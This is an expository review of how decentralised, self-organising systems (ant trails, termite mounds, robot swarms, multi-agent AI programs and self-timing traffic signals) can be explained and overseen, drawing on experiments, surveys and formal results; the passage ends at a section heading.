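# Explaining and overseeing self-organising systems that have no central controller

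## Systems without a controller, and what explaining and overseeing them means

In a decentralised system, components act on local information and none of them directs the rest. Ant colonies are the textbook example, and others include robot swarms, markets and populations of AI programs. Such components are usually called *agents*, meaning anything that senses, decides and acts for itself, such as an insect, a robot, a trading program, or a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) that someone has given tools and a task. Large populations of agents can produce trails, prices and shared habits that look planned, and they can produce crashes and other harm in the same way. Because no central controller made the decisions, anyone who wants to explain the system's behaviour, stop it, or find a person who must answer for it has to start from many small local decisions, each of which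 may have been sensible.

Some decentralised systems produce order, and that order needs explaining. The word "decentralised" doesn't explain it, because it describes only where control is located. A thousand people doing their laundry at home are also decentralised, but they produce no pattern.

### Order without a plan

Self-organisation is the formation of order in a whole system through interactions among its parts, without an outside plan. In a review for biologists, Bonabeau, Theraulaz and colleagues (1997) stress that the parts follow their rules using only local information, without reference to the overall pattern. They also list four things such systems need. Positive feedback turns a small lead into a large one, as when ants follow a trail and strengthen it by walking on it. Negative feedback, such as an exhausted food source or a shortage of free foragers, stops the growth. Random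 variation creates the small leads, and the agents must encounter one another, or one another's traces, often enough for the process to work.

Termites of the genus *Macrotermes* show why that last condition matters. Workers drop soil pellets containing pheromone, a scent that attracts other workers, and at first they drop them anywhere. Once a heap reaches a critical size, its scent attracts enough workers to keep adding pellets, and a pillar rises. If there are too few builders, the scent fades between visits and no pillar forms, even though each termite behaves in the same way.

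The same insects also build in a way that does not count as self-organisation. When they raise a royal chamber around the queen, her body supplies the pattern. She gives off a pheromone that thins out with distance, and workers deposit soil only where its concentration falls within a certain range. When experimenters moved a queen, workers built walls around her at a roughly constant distance from her body. A wax dummy had no such effect. Bonabeau and colleagues call this a template, and note that it needs no critical number of workers and does not lead to several possible outcomes. An orderly result from many workers is therefore not enough to show that a system organised itself, and it is worth checking first whether a template supplied the pattern.

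Termites building a pillar coordinate without meeting, because each pellet one termite leaves is a cue for the next. The French entomologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word *stigmergy* for this indirect coordination through traces left in the environment. In *Ant Colony Optimization*, Dorigo, Birattari and Stützle (2006) name two features that distinguish it from other communication. Insects exchange information by changing their surroundings, and only insects that come to the changed spot, or near it, can pick the information up. Because a trace stays in place, an investigator can measure or alter it without touching the agents, but a heap of pellets doesn't show which termite added which pellet.

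### Two meanings of emergence

Emergent behaviour is group-level behaviour that arises from interactions between agents and that nobody could infer from any single agent. Fromm's *Ten Questions about Emergence* places self-organisation at the border between a system and its environment, and emergence at the border between the parts and the whole, though in populations of agents the two usually occur together. Statistical measures meant to detect emergence presuppose some view of what the word means, and philosophers use it for two claims of very different strength.

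The stronger claim is that the whole has properties that cannot be deduced from any knowledge of its parts. David Chalmers, in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon strongly emergent when truths about it are not deducible, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. C. D. Broad defended such a view in 1925. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, Broad held that the parts of certain wholes fully determine the properties of those wholes, but that one could not deduce these properties from even the most complete knowledge of the parts in isolation or in other combinations.

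Weak emergence is a more modest notion, which the philosopher Mark Bedau introduced to capture what scientists who study complex systems have in mind. A state of a system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the starting conditions and the rules, but only by simulation. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* records a standing objection, which it credits to Wilson (2013), that this definition makes emergence a fact about what people can work out and tells us little about the world. That may be a serious objection in metaphysics, but it hardly matters for oversight, because the overseer's difficulty is what people can work out and how soon.

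The choice between the two claims has practical consequences. If collective behaviour were strongly emergent, studying the agents and their interactions could never explain it. If it is weakly emergent, an explanation exists, but finding it requires a model of the interactions, data on the starting conditions, and enough computing time to run the model. Ant trails, robot swarms and markets do not seem to require the strong claim. But even weak emergence limits prediction. Fromm holds that one can roughly predict what types of pattern a system will show, but not exactly when or in every detail.

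### Ants on two equal bridges

In 1990 Jean-Louis Deneubourg and colleagues published an experiment simple enough to follow ant by ant. A bridge with two branches of equal length joined a nest of Argentine ants to a food source. The ants lay pheromone as they walk and tend to follow it where it is strong. *Ant Algorithms for Discrete Optimization* (Dorigo, Di Caro and Gambardella, 1999) reproduces a typical thirty-minute trial, in which the upper branch took most of the traffic after a short unsettled phase, although no ant had compared the two branches.

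A one-line rule reproduces the result. The chance that the next ant takes branch A is

P(A) = (k + A)^n / ((k + A)^n + (k + B)^n)

where A and B count the earlier crossings of each branch. The constant k sets how much traffic it takes before the trail matters, and n sets how sharply the ants respond to a difference. In computer simulations the values that matched the real ants were about k = 20 and n = 2. The rule treats crossings as a stand-in for pheromone and ignores evaporation, which Dorigo and colleagues think reasonable for an experiment lasting about an hour.

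The first ant faces two branches with no pheromone and chooses at random. After 10 crossings of A and 5 of B, the chance that the next ant takes A is 30² / (30² + 25²), or 0.59. After 60 crossings of A and 20 of B, it is 80² / (80² + 40²), or 0.80. The last column below gives the same chance if somebody first paints branch B with as much pheromone as 20 crossings would leave.

| Crossings of A | Crossings of B | A's share so far | Chance the next ant takes A | Chance after treating B |
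|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| 60 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 500 | 20 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The third and fourth columns show that when 10 ants have taken A and 5 have taken B, the next ant is less likely to take A than past traffic would suggest, so A's lead tends to shrink as a share of the total. At 60 and 20, the next ant is more likely to take A than past traffic would suggest, so the lead tends to grow. With n = 2, the change happens when A multiplied by B passes k squared, here 400. This is why the colony wavers between A and B at first and later settles on one.

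So the rule explains why one branch wins, but not which one. Swapping A and B leaves the formula unchanged, and when Deneubourg and colleagues repeated the experiment, each branch became the favourite in about half the trials. *Key Factors for the Emergence of Collective Decision in Invertebrates* describes this as the usual signature of a collective choice between identical options, with results over many repeats clustering at the two extremes and few falling in between. Someone who asks why the ants took the *upper* branch on a particular afternoon needs a record of the first few dozen crossings, which would trace the choice back only to chance turnings.

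The rule shows where an outsider could intervene. The pheromone can be wiped off or added to, a gate can close a branch, and a designer of artificial ants can change k or n, or make the trail evaporate faster so that old choices count for less. Timing matters more than the choice of tool. A dose worth twenty crossings makes B the strong favourite on clean branches, but makes almost no difference when the crossings stand at 500 to 20. Bonabeau and colleagues report a similar effect in real ants: if experimenters offer a shorter branch only after the ants have marked a longer one, trail-following alone cannot switch the colony to it. Colonies of another species, *Lasius niger*, do switch, because an ant halfway along the long branch often notices, from its own memory, that it is heading in the wrong direction and makes a U-turn.

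Researchers fitted the formula to what colonies did without measuring how single ants respond, which limits what it can explain. In *Individual Rules for Trail Pattern Formation in Argentine Ants (Linepithema humile)*, Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012) measured this response using about 600,000 observations of ants moving in an empty arena. An ant's turning angle depended on the difference between the amounts of pheromone on its left and right, divided by their sum. This proportional response is closer to n = 1 than to n = 2, and with n = 1 the formula would not lead a colony to settle on one branch. The individual and colony results are still compatible, because Perna and colleagues could derive a steep choice curve like the colony's from the gentler individual one once they added random error in the ants' direction of movement. In *Modeling shortest path selection of the ant Linepithema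 humile using psychophysical theory*, von Thienen, Metzler and Witte (2015) put measured values into a related model for branches of unequal length. The model explained the experiments satisfactorily only after they replaced the choice formula with a different response curve.

The feedback explanation still holds despite all of this. The formula is best taken as a summary of the colony's behaviour, since more than one individual rule can produce the same collective result. Anyone planning to intervene by changing the ants themselves would want to know which rule they follow.

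### Transparency, interpretability and explanation

People often use these three words interchangeably. Woodgate, Collins and colleagues (2026) distinguish between them in *Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, and the bridge makes the differences easy to see.

A system is transparent to an observer to the degree that the observer can get the relevant facts about it. A camera over the bridge and a running count of crossings would make the colony fairly transparent.

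Woodgate and colleagues define interpretability as the extent to which information reduces a particular observer's uncertainty or improves their predictions. The same data can therefore be interpretable to an engineer but useless to a judge. For example, a person who knows the rule can use the count "60 to 20" to predict fairly well which branch the next ant will take, while a passer-by learns only that one branch is busy.

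An explanation is an act of communication in which someone tries to make something understandable to someone else. It is useful if it is truthful and helps the listener make better inferences. "A few more ants took the upper branch in the first minutes, and their scent drew others to it" is an explanation in this sense. An advantage of this definition is that we can test it by checking whether people who have heard the explanation predict better than people who have not.

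A good explanation depends on who it is for. Users want to know whether to rely on a system, regulators want to know whether it is safe, and builders want to find the fault. People affected by a decision want to know whether it was fair and what would have changed it. Woodgate and colleagues also distinguish groups that act on a joint intention, such as a committee, from aggregates whose members each act for themselves. We can explain what a committee does by citing its reasons, but we should explain what an aggregate does by giving a causal history, so it would be a mistake to say that the colony "wanted" the upper branch.

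More transparency can also make outcomes worse. In a traffic study that Woodgate and colleagues cite, telling every queuing driver about an extra road could lengthen the delay for everyone, because they all switched to it. Telling only some of the drivers could leave everyone better off, though some more than others. Publishing information in a decentralised system is itself an intervention, because it changes what the agents do.

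### Why explaining each model is not enough

Explaining each model separately and then combining the explanations may not be enough to oversee a population of AI agents, because individuals can behave differently in a group, as cockroaches do. Laurent Salazar, Nicolis and colleagues (2017), in *Group choices seemingly at odds with individual preferences*, gave American cockroaches two shelters, one of them scented with vanillin. Insects on their own went to the scented shelter more often and stayed there longer, but groups more often chose the unscented one. A prediction about the group based only on solitary cockroaches would have been wrong.

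*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) argues that explaining each component of a system of language models may not explain why the system failed. Suppose an investigator has an explanation for every component: a map of the pixels that mattered to the vision module, a list of the words the language model gave weight to, and a log of the tools it called. These explanations have no common unit, so there is no obvious way to tell whether a perception error or a wrong tool call contributed more to the failure. The problem is harder when an error spreads across steps. In the paper's example, a perception error at one step narrows the reasoning two steps later, affects the choice of tool at the fourth step and causes a visible failure at the seventh. An explanation of any single step can be correct and still not explain the failure. Where many requests run at once, the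 investigator may face thousands of such explanations, with no easy way to tell which belong to the request that failed.

Standard methods of assigning credit do not solve the problem. SHAP, a popular method, scores each input to a model by comparing results across all combinations of inputs. Zhu and colleagues point out that many of these combinations make no sense when the inputs are parts of a working system. Without the perception module, for example, the planner has nothing to plan with, so there is no meaningful result to compare.

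This argument has no experiment behind it, and many of the systems that Zhu and colleagues discuss have an orchestrator, a component that hands out tasks to the rest. The argument probably applies more strongly to systems without one, since an orchestrator's log gives investigators at least one place to look. Their conclusion that system-level behaviour cannot be reduced to the sum of component-level explanations need not be a claim of strong emergence like Broad's, though it may sound like one. The sum fails because it leaves out information about interactions, namely which components affected which others and in what order. Investigators can record that information and put it into a simulation, so this diagnosis is much more hopeful than strong emergence.

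Explanations of single agents are still useful in several ways. Zhu and colleagues accept that existing methods work well on perception modules, and these explanations are the way to find a component that is plainly broken. Measuring individuals can also show that an account of the group is wrong, as tracking single ants did for the bridge formula. A remedy may also lie in the individual agent's behaviour, as with the U-turns of *Lasius niger*. However, a language model's account of its own reasoning deserves less trust than it usually gets, because it can be fluent and persuasive without matching the computation that produced the answer.

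### The four tasks of oversight

Oversight here means noticing a problem, explaining it, intervening, and assigning responsibility. The following sections assess ten cases on each task separately, because success at one does not bring success at the others. For example, a person can close a branch of the bridge without knowing about pheromone, and a biologist can explain the colony's behaviour fully but too late for the explanation to be useful.

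A shift in the group's behaviour is hard to notice when every agent is behaving normally. An observer watching one branch sees only ants walking. Even an observer who counts the ants on both branches must decide when a lead means anything. If each ant chose at random with equal odds, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 5 would occur about three times in ten, so raising an alarm at that stage would be unreasonable. A split at least as uneven as 60 to 20 would occur less than once in a hundred thousand tries, but by then the colony already strongly favours one branch. Intervention is easiest before the evidence is good. An overseer can act on weak evidence and accept false alarms, or build the system so that late intervention still works.

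Explaining a system here means giving a particular person a usable answer to why it behaved as it did, or what would have changed its behaviour. As in the bridge example, this may require both a mechanism for the general pattern and a record of the particular event. Records are often the scarcer of the two. Zhu and colleagues note that few deployed systems of AI agents keep detailed logs of reasoning steps or of messages between agents.

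Intervening requires something that can be changed and someone with the authority to change it. An intervention may change the agents' rule, the traces they leave, the layout of their surroundings or their number. Termites, for example, stop building pillars if enough of them are removed. In most systems that people build, a different party controls each of these. The firm that wrote a trading agent's rule may have no control over the market, and the market's operator cannot rewrite the agent.

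Assigning responsibility means settling who must answer for an outcome and who can be made to put it right. Woodgate and colleagues see determining which agents were responsible for a specific result as a main purpose of auditing. On the bridge, no ant can be singled out, because every ant did the same ordinary thing and the result would have been much the same without any one of them. In systems that people have built, responsibility could also lie with whoever wrote the rule, put the agents to work, ran the shared environment or made money from it. The danger is that no candidate fits, which is called a responsibility gap, or that the wrong one is blamed. Zhu and colleagues borrow the phrase "moral crumple zone" for the second possibility, in which the blame falls on the human supervisor, who may have had neither the information to notice the problem nor the means to stop it.

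## Robot swarms: what operators ask and what they can change

A robot swarm is a decentralised system of many fairly simple robots, each of which chooses its next move from what it senses of its surroundings and nearest neighbours. Kolling, Walker and colleagues (2015), in *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms*, use this to distinguish swarms from other groups of robots, which have explicit goals, plans and roles. Nobody specifies what a swarm as a whole should do at each moment. Under a well-known set of rules that Craig Reynolds wrote in 1987 to animate birds, each member avoids collisions, matches its neighbours' velocity and stays close to them. Robots that follow these rules travel as a flock without an explicit instruction to form one.

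Engineers like swarms partly because losing a few robots rarely matters. But Winfield, Swana and colleagues knew of no commercial deployment when they wrote *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world* (2025), so the evidence on operators comes mostly from simulations and laboratories. They say that a swarm working among people needs human monitoring and sometimes intervention. An operator may see that the robots' rules are failing, know something the robots cannot sense, or want the swarm to do something else.

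### Why nobody can follow every robot

Kolling and colleagues describe an operator's work the way computer scientists describe algorithms, by how it grows with the number of robots, n. If the robots work independently and each needs the same attention, effort grows in proportion to n, written O(n). At ten seconds per robot, one round of 100 robots takes almost seventeen minutes. Effort grows faster than n if the operator has to manage dependencies between robots, as when several push the same box. Drawing a search area on a map takes the same effort for ten robots as for a thousand, written O(1), provided that the robots can avoid collisions by themselves. This constant effort makes swarms attractive to operators, but splitting a swarm into groups with separate orders increases the work.

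Operators often don't need to follow each robot to steer a swarm. In an experiment that Kolling and colleagues review, operators who saw only a foraging swarm's centre and average direction steered it about as well as those who saw every robot's position. But an operator who wants to know why the swarm missed something may need the details that an average leaves out.

### What 26 experts would ask

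Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn (2023), in *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)*, asked specialists what they would want a swarm to explain. They recruited through two research mailing lists and kept 26 respondents, all with more than a year's experience of swarm robotics. The respondents imagined a swarm of drones looking for survivors after a hurricane had hit a settlement. They considered one failure in which the drones suddenly stop on the way and another in which they miss some of the casualties. For each failure, the respondents wrote down what they would ask to debug it and what they thought had caused it.

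The researchers sorted the answers into six categories. The table counts mentions, so one expert can appear several times.

| Category | Example of a question | Questions | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among robots | How many robots detected the casualties? | 18 | 24 |
| Route | Why this route and not another? | 14 | 22 |
| Division of tasks | What if this cluster did the other task? | 8 | 14 |
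| Communication | How accurately do the robots exchange information? | 6 | 19 |
| Design | How did the designers choose the swarm's size? | 6 | 5 |
| Hardware | What are the limits of the sensors? | 5 | 16 |

Agreement comes first because the robots in such a swarm combine their observations before the swarm decides. The experts wanted to know how many robots supported the decision, whether there was a competing view and how support was changing. None of these questions applies to a single robot, so explaining each robot separately would not answer them.

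The experts proposed conflicting explanations. One suggested that the stopped drones were charging their batteries, another that they were avoiding obstacles, and a third that some were slow and the rest were waiting. All three are plausible and might look the same from a distance, so an operator would need a record of battery levels, obstacles and speeds to tell them apart. Naiseh and colleagues did not test any explanation on an operator, so their survey is a better guide to what designers should record than to which explanations work.

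The experts also named three obstacles. Reading an explanation takes time, which an operator in an emergency may not have. As the swarm grows, explanations become harder to produce and more of the detail is irrelevant to any particular user. An explanation may also be unsound because messages from the robots are missing or late, in which case it describes a state that the swarm has already left. One expert thought it better to withhold such explanations. There is some evidence that filtering helps with the second obstacle. In an experiment by Mualla and colleagues, reported in the survey, people preferred filtered explanations to a full set from every robot, and trusted and understood the swarm more with them. It would be useful to know whether they also predicted its behaviour better.

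### Steering twenty robots from a tablet

In *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces*, Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025) had 31 people, mostly students, guide a simulated swarm from a tablet. Twenty robots searched a space 120 metres square for a target, sharing the best positions they had found with robots nearby. Messages on the tablet warned participants about hazards, which destroyed any robot that entered them. Participants could tap a cell on the map to make the robots avoid it, or swipe to push nearby robots for a few seconds. The hazards appeared at scattered points, moved around, or spread from one point like a fire. Each person did two five-minute tasks with each type of hazard, for a total of 186 tasks.

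At the end of the task, the nearest surviving robot was within 12 metres of the target in 98% of tasks and the median robot in 85%, but the farthest was that close in only 19%. Participants lost more than five of the twenty robots in almost half of the tasks. Spreading hazards left the robots most scattered, and moving hazards destroyed the most robots, with a median of seven. The distances count only surviving robots, so a participant could score well on them even after losing half the swarm.

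Wattearachchi and colleagues take these figures as a sign that the interface works, but they had no baseline. The robots search for the target by themselves, so it is hard to say how much the participants contributed without trials in which nobody touched the tablet.

In *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*, Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025) also paused each task twice and asked participants what was going on. They used the answers to measure situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. Some measures of perceiving and anticipating were associated with better performance. Researchers could use similar tests to evaluate explanations.

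### Four ways of influencing a swarm

The tablet let operators change the robots' surroundings by marking a cell and push the robots themselves by swiping. In their survey, Kolling and colleagues distinguish four ways of influencing a swarm, which operators can combine.

An operator can choose the swarm's algorithm, for example by switching from "spread out" to "gather". This takes few messages and leaves the details to the robots, but the operator has to predict what each behaviour will do in a particular place. People can learn to make these predictions. In one experiment, participants chose between these two behaviours to cover as much as possible of a space full of obstacles, and their choices improved from about 60% correct to 80% over 50 trials.

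Setting parameters means keeping the algorithm and changing the numbers in it. In a model of animal groups by Couzin and colleagues, each member moves away from others that are very close, aligns with those somewhat farther off and approaches those farther still. Changing the radii of these zones can turn a loose swarm into a rotating ring or a group moving in parallel. The effect is hard to predict because it arises from interactions between members. Kolling and colleagues found almost no studies in which people controlled a swarm this way. In a recent example, *Fluidic Body* (Eguchi, 2026), seventeen participants steered a swarm by changing fluid-like properties of its motion. The study compared this controller with a baseline in three environments on speed, reliability and the operators' experience.

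Operators usually change the environment by placing virtual pheromones or beacons. As with termites, the mark stays in place and affects any robots that come near, while the robots keep following their original rules. Operators have controlled up to 50,000 simulated robots with virtual pheromones. However, *Human Swarm Interaction* (Kolling, Sycara and colleagues, 2013) found that untrained operators in a foraging task did better when they selected robots and gave them a behaviour directly than when they placed beacons. Simple autonomous swarms outperformed the operators in open spaces, but the operators adapted better when there were obstacles, which suggests that intervention helps most where the local rules work poorly.

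Patel, Xu and Pinciroli (2019), in *Mixed-Granularity Human-Swarm Interaction*, got a different result with a different task. Ten participants had robots push an object into a goal region. When they could only command robots, the median was 52 interactions. When they could also drag a virtual copy of the object to its destination, it was one, and they reported a lower mental load. Much of the difference must come from automation, because dragging the object started a ready-made pushing routine. That routine relied on central software and tracking cameras, so the result may not apply to a fully decentralised swarm. In *Freehand Sketching for End-User Programming of Robot Swarms* (2026), twenty participants also specified a result and left the movements to the system. They drew any formation they liked and watched physical robots form it.

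The fourth way is to steer a few members and let their influence spread. Experiments have compared leaders that other robots can recognise with leaders that look like any other robot and only shift their neighbours' average. Recognisable leaders gave operators better control overall, but the inconspicuous ones did better when the robots' sensors were very unreliable. In *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm* (2026), 16 participants each controlled one robot in a team of autonomous robots for 20 rounds and rated the team's warmth, competence and joint effort. These ratings measure participants' impressions of the team, and participants may still have had little idea why it moved as it did.

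All four ways depend on what the designers provided. An operator cannot place a virtual pheromone if the robots cannot detect it, or switch them to a behaviour that nobody programmed.

### When it helps to leave a swarm alone

A swarm needs time to settle after a command, so leaving it alone for a while can improve the result, and sending a new command too soon can make it worse. Phillip Walker and colleagues call this *neglect benevolence*. For robots that work independently, the usual assumption is instead that a robot's performance declines while the operator is busy elsewhere, so more attention is better.

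In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) had 21 people guide 40 simulated robots around a 100-by-100-metre field to find 40 targets. A target counted only when at least six robots detected it at once, so a scattered swarm was of little use. Participants could stop the swarm, give it a heading, or switch on rules that kept the robots from getting too close together or too far apart. Each robot misread headings by a random amount and corrected for this by averaging its intended heading with its neighbours' every two seconds.

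A small example shows why this takes time. Suppose four robots in a row misread a command by 40, 0, −20 and 20 degrees, and each averages its heading with those of the robots next to it. After one round the errors are 20, 7, 0 and 0 degrees, and after two rounds they are 13, 9, 2 and 0. The headings were up to 60 degrees apart and are now within 13 degrees of each other. A new command now would introduce new errors, and the robots would have to start averaging again. Meanwhile, robots with different headings drift apart, and those that lose sight of their neighbours have fewer headings to average.

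Everyone did the task three times: without delay, with a ten-second delay in each direction between operator and swarm, and with the same delay plus a display that predicted where the robots would be. Connectivity in the table is a standard measure from network theory, and a higher value means the swarm is less likely to break up.

| Condition | Targets found | Commands given | Connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
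| No delay | 19.9 | 27.8 | 0.084 |
| Delay | 16.7 | 17.8 | 0.111 |
| Delay with prediction | 18.9 | 18.9 | 0.116 |

The delay made people wait for the effect of each command, so they gave about a third fewer commands and the swarm held together better. But they also found fewer targets, so waiting alone did not improve the overall result. The third condition, with the predictive display, is more encouraging for the idea, because participants gave about a third fewer commands than without delay and did not find significantly fewer targets. The evidence is still indirect, because Walker and colleagues varied the delay and let participants decide how long to wait.

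*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) formally defines neglect benevolence, proves that it occurs in a class of linear systems, and gives an algorithm for finding the best time to intervene. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) reports that people can learn to come close to the best timing, and that displaying the quantities on which the robots are converging can help.

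The advice would be the opposite for the ant bridge, where each further ant strengthened an accidental lead, so anyone who wanted a different outcome had to act early. In Walker's swarm, each further round of averaging removed errors. An overseer has to know which kind of process is under way before deciding whether to wait. The case for waiting applies only to steering, not to an emergency stop, which in this experiment just switched off the robots' motors and needed no agreement among them.

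### Explaining behaviour that robots have learned

Robots can also learn their rules instead of receiving them from a programmer. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, usually in simulation, and adjusts itself to earn more reward. The resulting rule is a neural network, which nobody can understand just by reading it. In *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, Mi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied simulated predators and prey that had learned this way. A predator gained a point when it touched a prey, the prey lost a point, and movement carried a small penalty. No reward depended on grouping, but when predators were present the prey drew together and moved in the same direction.

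To find out what information a prey acts on, the researchers first scored the network's inputs with SHAP, which ranked the nearest predator's relative position as the strongest influence on turning. A high score does not prove that the herd depends on an input, so they also retrained the prey with some inputs removed. Prey that could not sense their neighbours' orientation still lined up and formed groups, while prey without relative positions did not. The prey were therefore not copying one another's direction, although an observer who knew Reynolds's flocking rules would probably have guessed that they were.

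To link each prey's turning to the herd, Mi and colleagues built an Agent Response Map. They placed a virtual prey, which the others could not sense, at every point in the space and recorded how the trained network would turn it. The response changes abruptly along lines equally far from the two nearest predators. Prey on opposite sides of such a line turn in different directions to escape and converge on the line. On this account, the herd is a by-product of each prey's own escape. In tests, the prey returned to these lines after the predators had moved, and stayed closer to the lines than prey following three hand-written flocking models.

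The method also worked on a cooperative task in which robots had to fill a shape. This time the researchers mapped how much future reward the network predicted at each point. The highest values were in the empty middle of the shape and moved to its edge as the middle filled up, which explains how the robots spread out without anyone assigning them places.

This is a better explanation than a list of important inputs, because it makes predictions that can fail. But it doesn't explain why the prey also moved in the same direction when there were no predators, and so no lines between predators to follow. Using the map also requires access to the trained network and a way to compute what a robot would sense at any point, which an engineer with a simulator has but an operator in the field may not.

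### Deriving the group's behaviour from the rules

Ideally, designers would know what a swarm will do before they release it. Luo, Liao and Meyer (2021), in *A Formal Framework for Reasoning about Agents' Independence in Self-organizing Multi-agent Systems*, use logic to try to prove how a group will behave from its local rules. In their example, two trains approach opposite ends of a tunnel that has room for only one. Each signals to the other how urgent its journey is, and the more urgent train goes first. If they are equally urgent, the rules specify which goes first. One can prove that both trains get through if both follow the rules, and that neither can guarantee this alone. Such proofs could be very useful for intervention, because if a particular group of agents produces some property independently of the others, an engineer who wants to change that property knows which agents to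 change.

Checking a system this way is difficult because it takes exponential time. Forty robots with only ten possible states each have 10^40 joint states. Luo and colleagues reduce the work by dividing the system into groups that take no input from outside, but a tightly connected swarm may have few such groups.

*The Insufficiency of Formal Design Methods* (Edmonds and Bryson, 2004) argues that the problem is more fundamental than computing time. It shows that no general method can turn every formal specification into a program that meets it, even when such a program exists. The proof rests on Alan Turing's result that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. For the first n programs and the first n inputs, the answers fit into a finite table, so a program that looks them up must exist. If some method could produce a program from any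 specification, we could specify a table large enough to include any given case, have the method produce it and read off the answer. That would solve Turing's problem, which is impossible. A general method for checking programs against specifications is impossible for the same reason, because we could generate every possible table of the right size and check each one until we found the correct one.

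Keeping the agents simple does not avoid the problem. Edmonds and Bryson describe agents that only pass tokens to one another and choose their next plan by testing whether an agent's store is empty. A system of such agents can compute anything a computer can.

These results concern all possible programs, so proofs about particular programs are still possible. The token system needs stores that can grow without limit, which no real robot has, and the models of Luo and colleagues are finite. Nagavalli and colleagues proved their theorem by restricting it to one class of systems. Kolling and colleagues cite proofs that robots will gather at one point if they can locate their neighbours and there are no obstacles. Designers can also settle for limits built into each agent's rule, as with some traffic signals that set their own timing. Dignum and Sonenberg, in *A Dialogical Argument for the Usefulness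 of Logic in MAS*, also defend formal methods and point to some successes. They were answering an essay by Edmonds, *How Formal Logic Can Fail*, and thought some of its claims exaggerated.

Edmonds and Bryson are more persuasive about practice. A proof about a model applies to a real swarm only as far as the model is accurate, and real places have obstacles, faulty sensors and people who change their habits once the system arrives. They conclude that the claim that a complex system will behave as intended is only a hypothesis, which its builders have to test by experiment. Fromm's *On Engineering and Emergence* reaches a similar view and compares the search for simple rules behind a complex pattern to the problem of science in general.

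They propose publishing reusable code together with testable predictions about its behaviour and a record of the tests, including the range of conditions and the number of runs. For a swarm, one prediction might be that forty robots will agree on a heading within a certain time if their errors stay below a certain size. An operator could use this to decide how long to wait before sending the next command.

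Such a record could also help assign responsibility. Winfield and colleagues adopt ten safety questions for swarms from Hunt and Hauert, and the one on accountability is whether the swarm's failures can be analysed. Analysing a failure does not by itself determine who is responsible for it, but a record of tests would at least show whether an organisation had used the swarm in untested conditions.

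## Traffic signals that set their own timing: local rules with safety limits

Most traffic signals repeat a fixed cycle that engineers work out in advance for typical conditions, such as the morning rush. Neighbouring junctions share a cycle length so that cars on a main road meet one green light after another, in a "green wave". In *Self-Control of Traffic Lights and Vehicle Flows in Urban Road Networks*, Lämmer and Helbing (2008) object that such plans are designed for average conditions that never occur exactly. Green lights last longer than necessary in case many cars arrive, and a green wave along one road tends to obstruct the traffic that crosses it. Recomputing the best plan for a whole city every few seconds is also impractical, because the computing time grows too fast with the number of junctions.

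Lämmer and Helbing propose signals without a central plan, in which each junction uses only data about its own incoming roads. The idea came from crowds moving in both directions through a narrow passage. Pressure builds up on the waiting side until it clearly exceeds the pressure on the other, and then the flow reverses as if a traffic light controlled it. The signals affect one another through the cars they release, much as termites do through the pellets they drop. Their method also limits how badly the network as a whole can perform, and each junction enforces that limit by itself.

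### Forecasting arrivals and ranking the streams

Detectors count the cars that enter a road, and the speed limit gives the time at which each should reach the stop line. From this the junction calculates how many seconds of green, g, it would take to clear the queue, including cars that join while the queue is clearing:

cars gone so far + g × Q = cars due by the time (now + s + g)

Q is the rate at which queued cars leave on green, about one car every two seconds per lane. The setup time s is the few seconds the junction needs to empty before a new stream of traffic can start. The green would serve n = g × Q cars.

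The junction then ranks the streams by

priority = n / (p + s + g)

which is roughly the number of cars served per second, counting the time lost in switching. The penalty p is zero for the stream that already has green. For the others it is the extra waiting that an interruption would cause the current stream, averaged over that stream's cars, because the light would have to change back later. The stream with the highest priority gets the green, and the junction keeps updating the ranking.

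Suppose street A has one lane, a green light and ten cars left, with no more coming. Those cars need 20 seconds to clear, so A's priority is 10/20, or 0.50. Street B has two lanes and a red light, and can clear one car per second. Each switch takes five seconds.

| Cars B would serve | B's priority | Extra waiting if A finishes first | Extra waiting if the light switches now | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
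| 6 | 0.38 | 120 car-seconds | 160 car-seconds | A keeps green |
| 15 | 0.60 | 300 car-seconds | 250 car-seconds | Switch to B |

With six cars on B, letting A finish makes each of them wait 20 seconds, or 120 car-seconds in total. Switching at once would make ten cars wait 16 seconds each, or 160 car-seconds: five seconds for the setup, six for B's green and five to change back. If nine more cars approach on B in a tight group, due at the stop line just as the first six have left, B's priority jumps to 0.60, the light switches, and the group drives through without stopping. Green waves form this way without anyone planning them.

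### How good local choices can let queues grow

The ranking favours wide roads. A stream waiting at red always has a priority below its own Q, so a single-lane street can never reach 0.5, however long its queue. A two-lane street reaches 0.5 with about ten cars. If two main streets alternate, and each collects more than ten cars while the other has green, a single-lane side street never gets a green light.

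Lämmer and Helbing found this weakness in simulations of a junction with two main streets and two side streets. They measured how busy the junction was by its utilisation, the sum of the shares of time that each traffic stream needs a green light. Above a utilisation of about 0.6, the ranking rule became unstable, meaning that queues grew without limit, even though the junction had enough capacity for all the traffic.

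Connecting junctions can cause instability even when each works perfectly alone. Lämmer and Helbing show this with a simpler rule that keeps a street's light green until its queue has cleared. This rule is the best possible one for a certain junction with two streams. They then connected two such junctions with roads in both directions, keeping the inflow the same. Each junction spent long periods giving a green light to a street whose queue had already cleared, while holding back cars that its neighbour could have been serving. The queues grew from one round to the next. Testing the rule at a single junction would not have revealed this problem. Lämmer and Helbing note that many decentralised designs were tested only at single junctions or on one-way streets, and suggest that this may be why most never reached real roads.

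### A second rule that takes over when a queue gets too long

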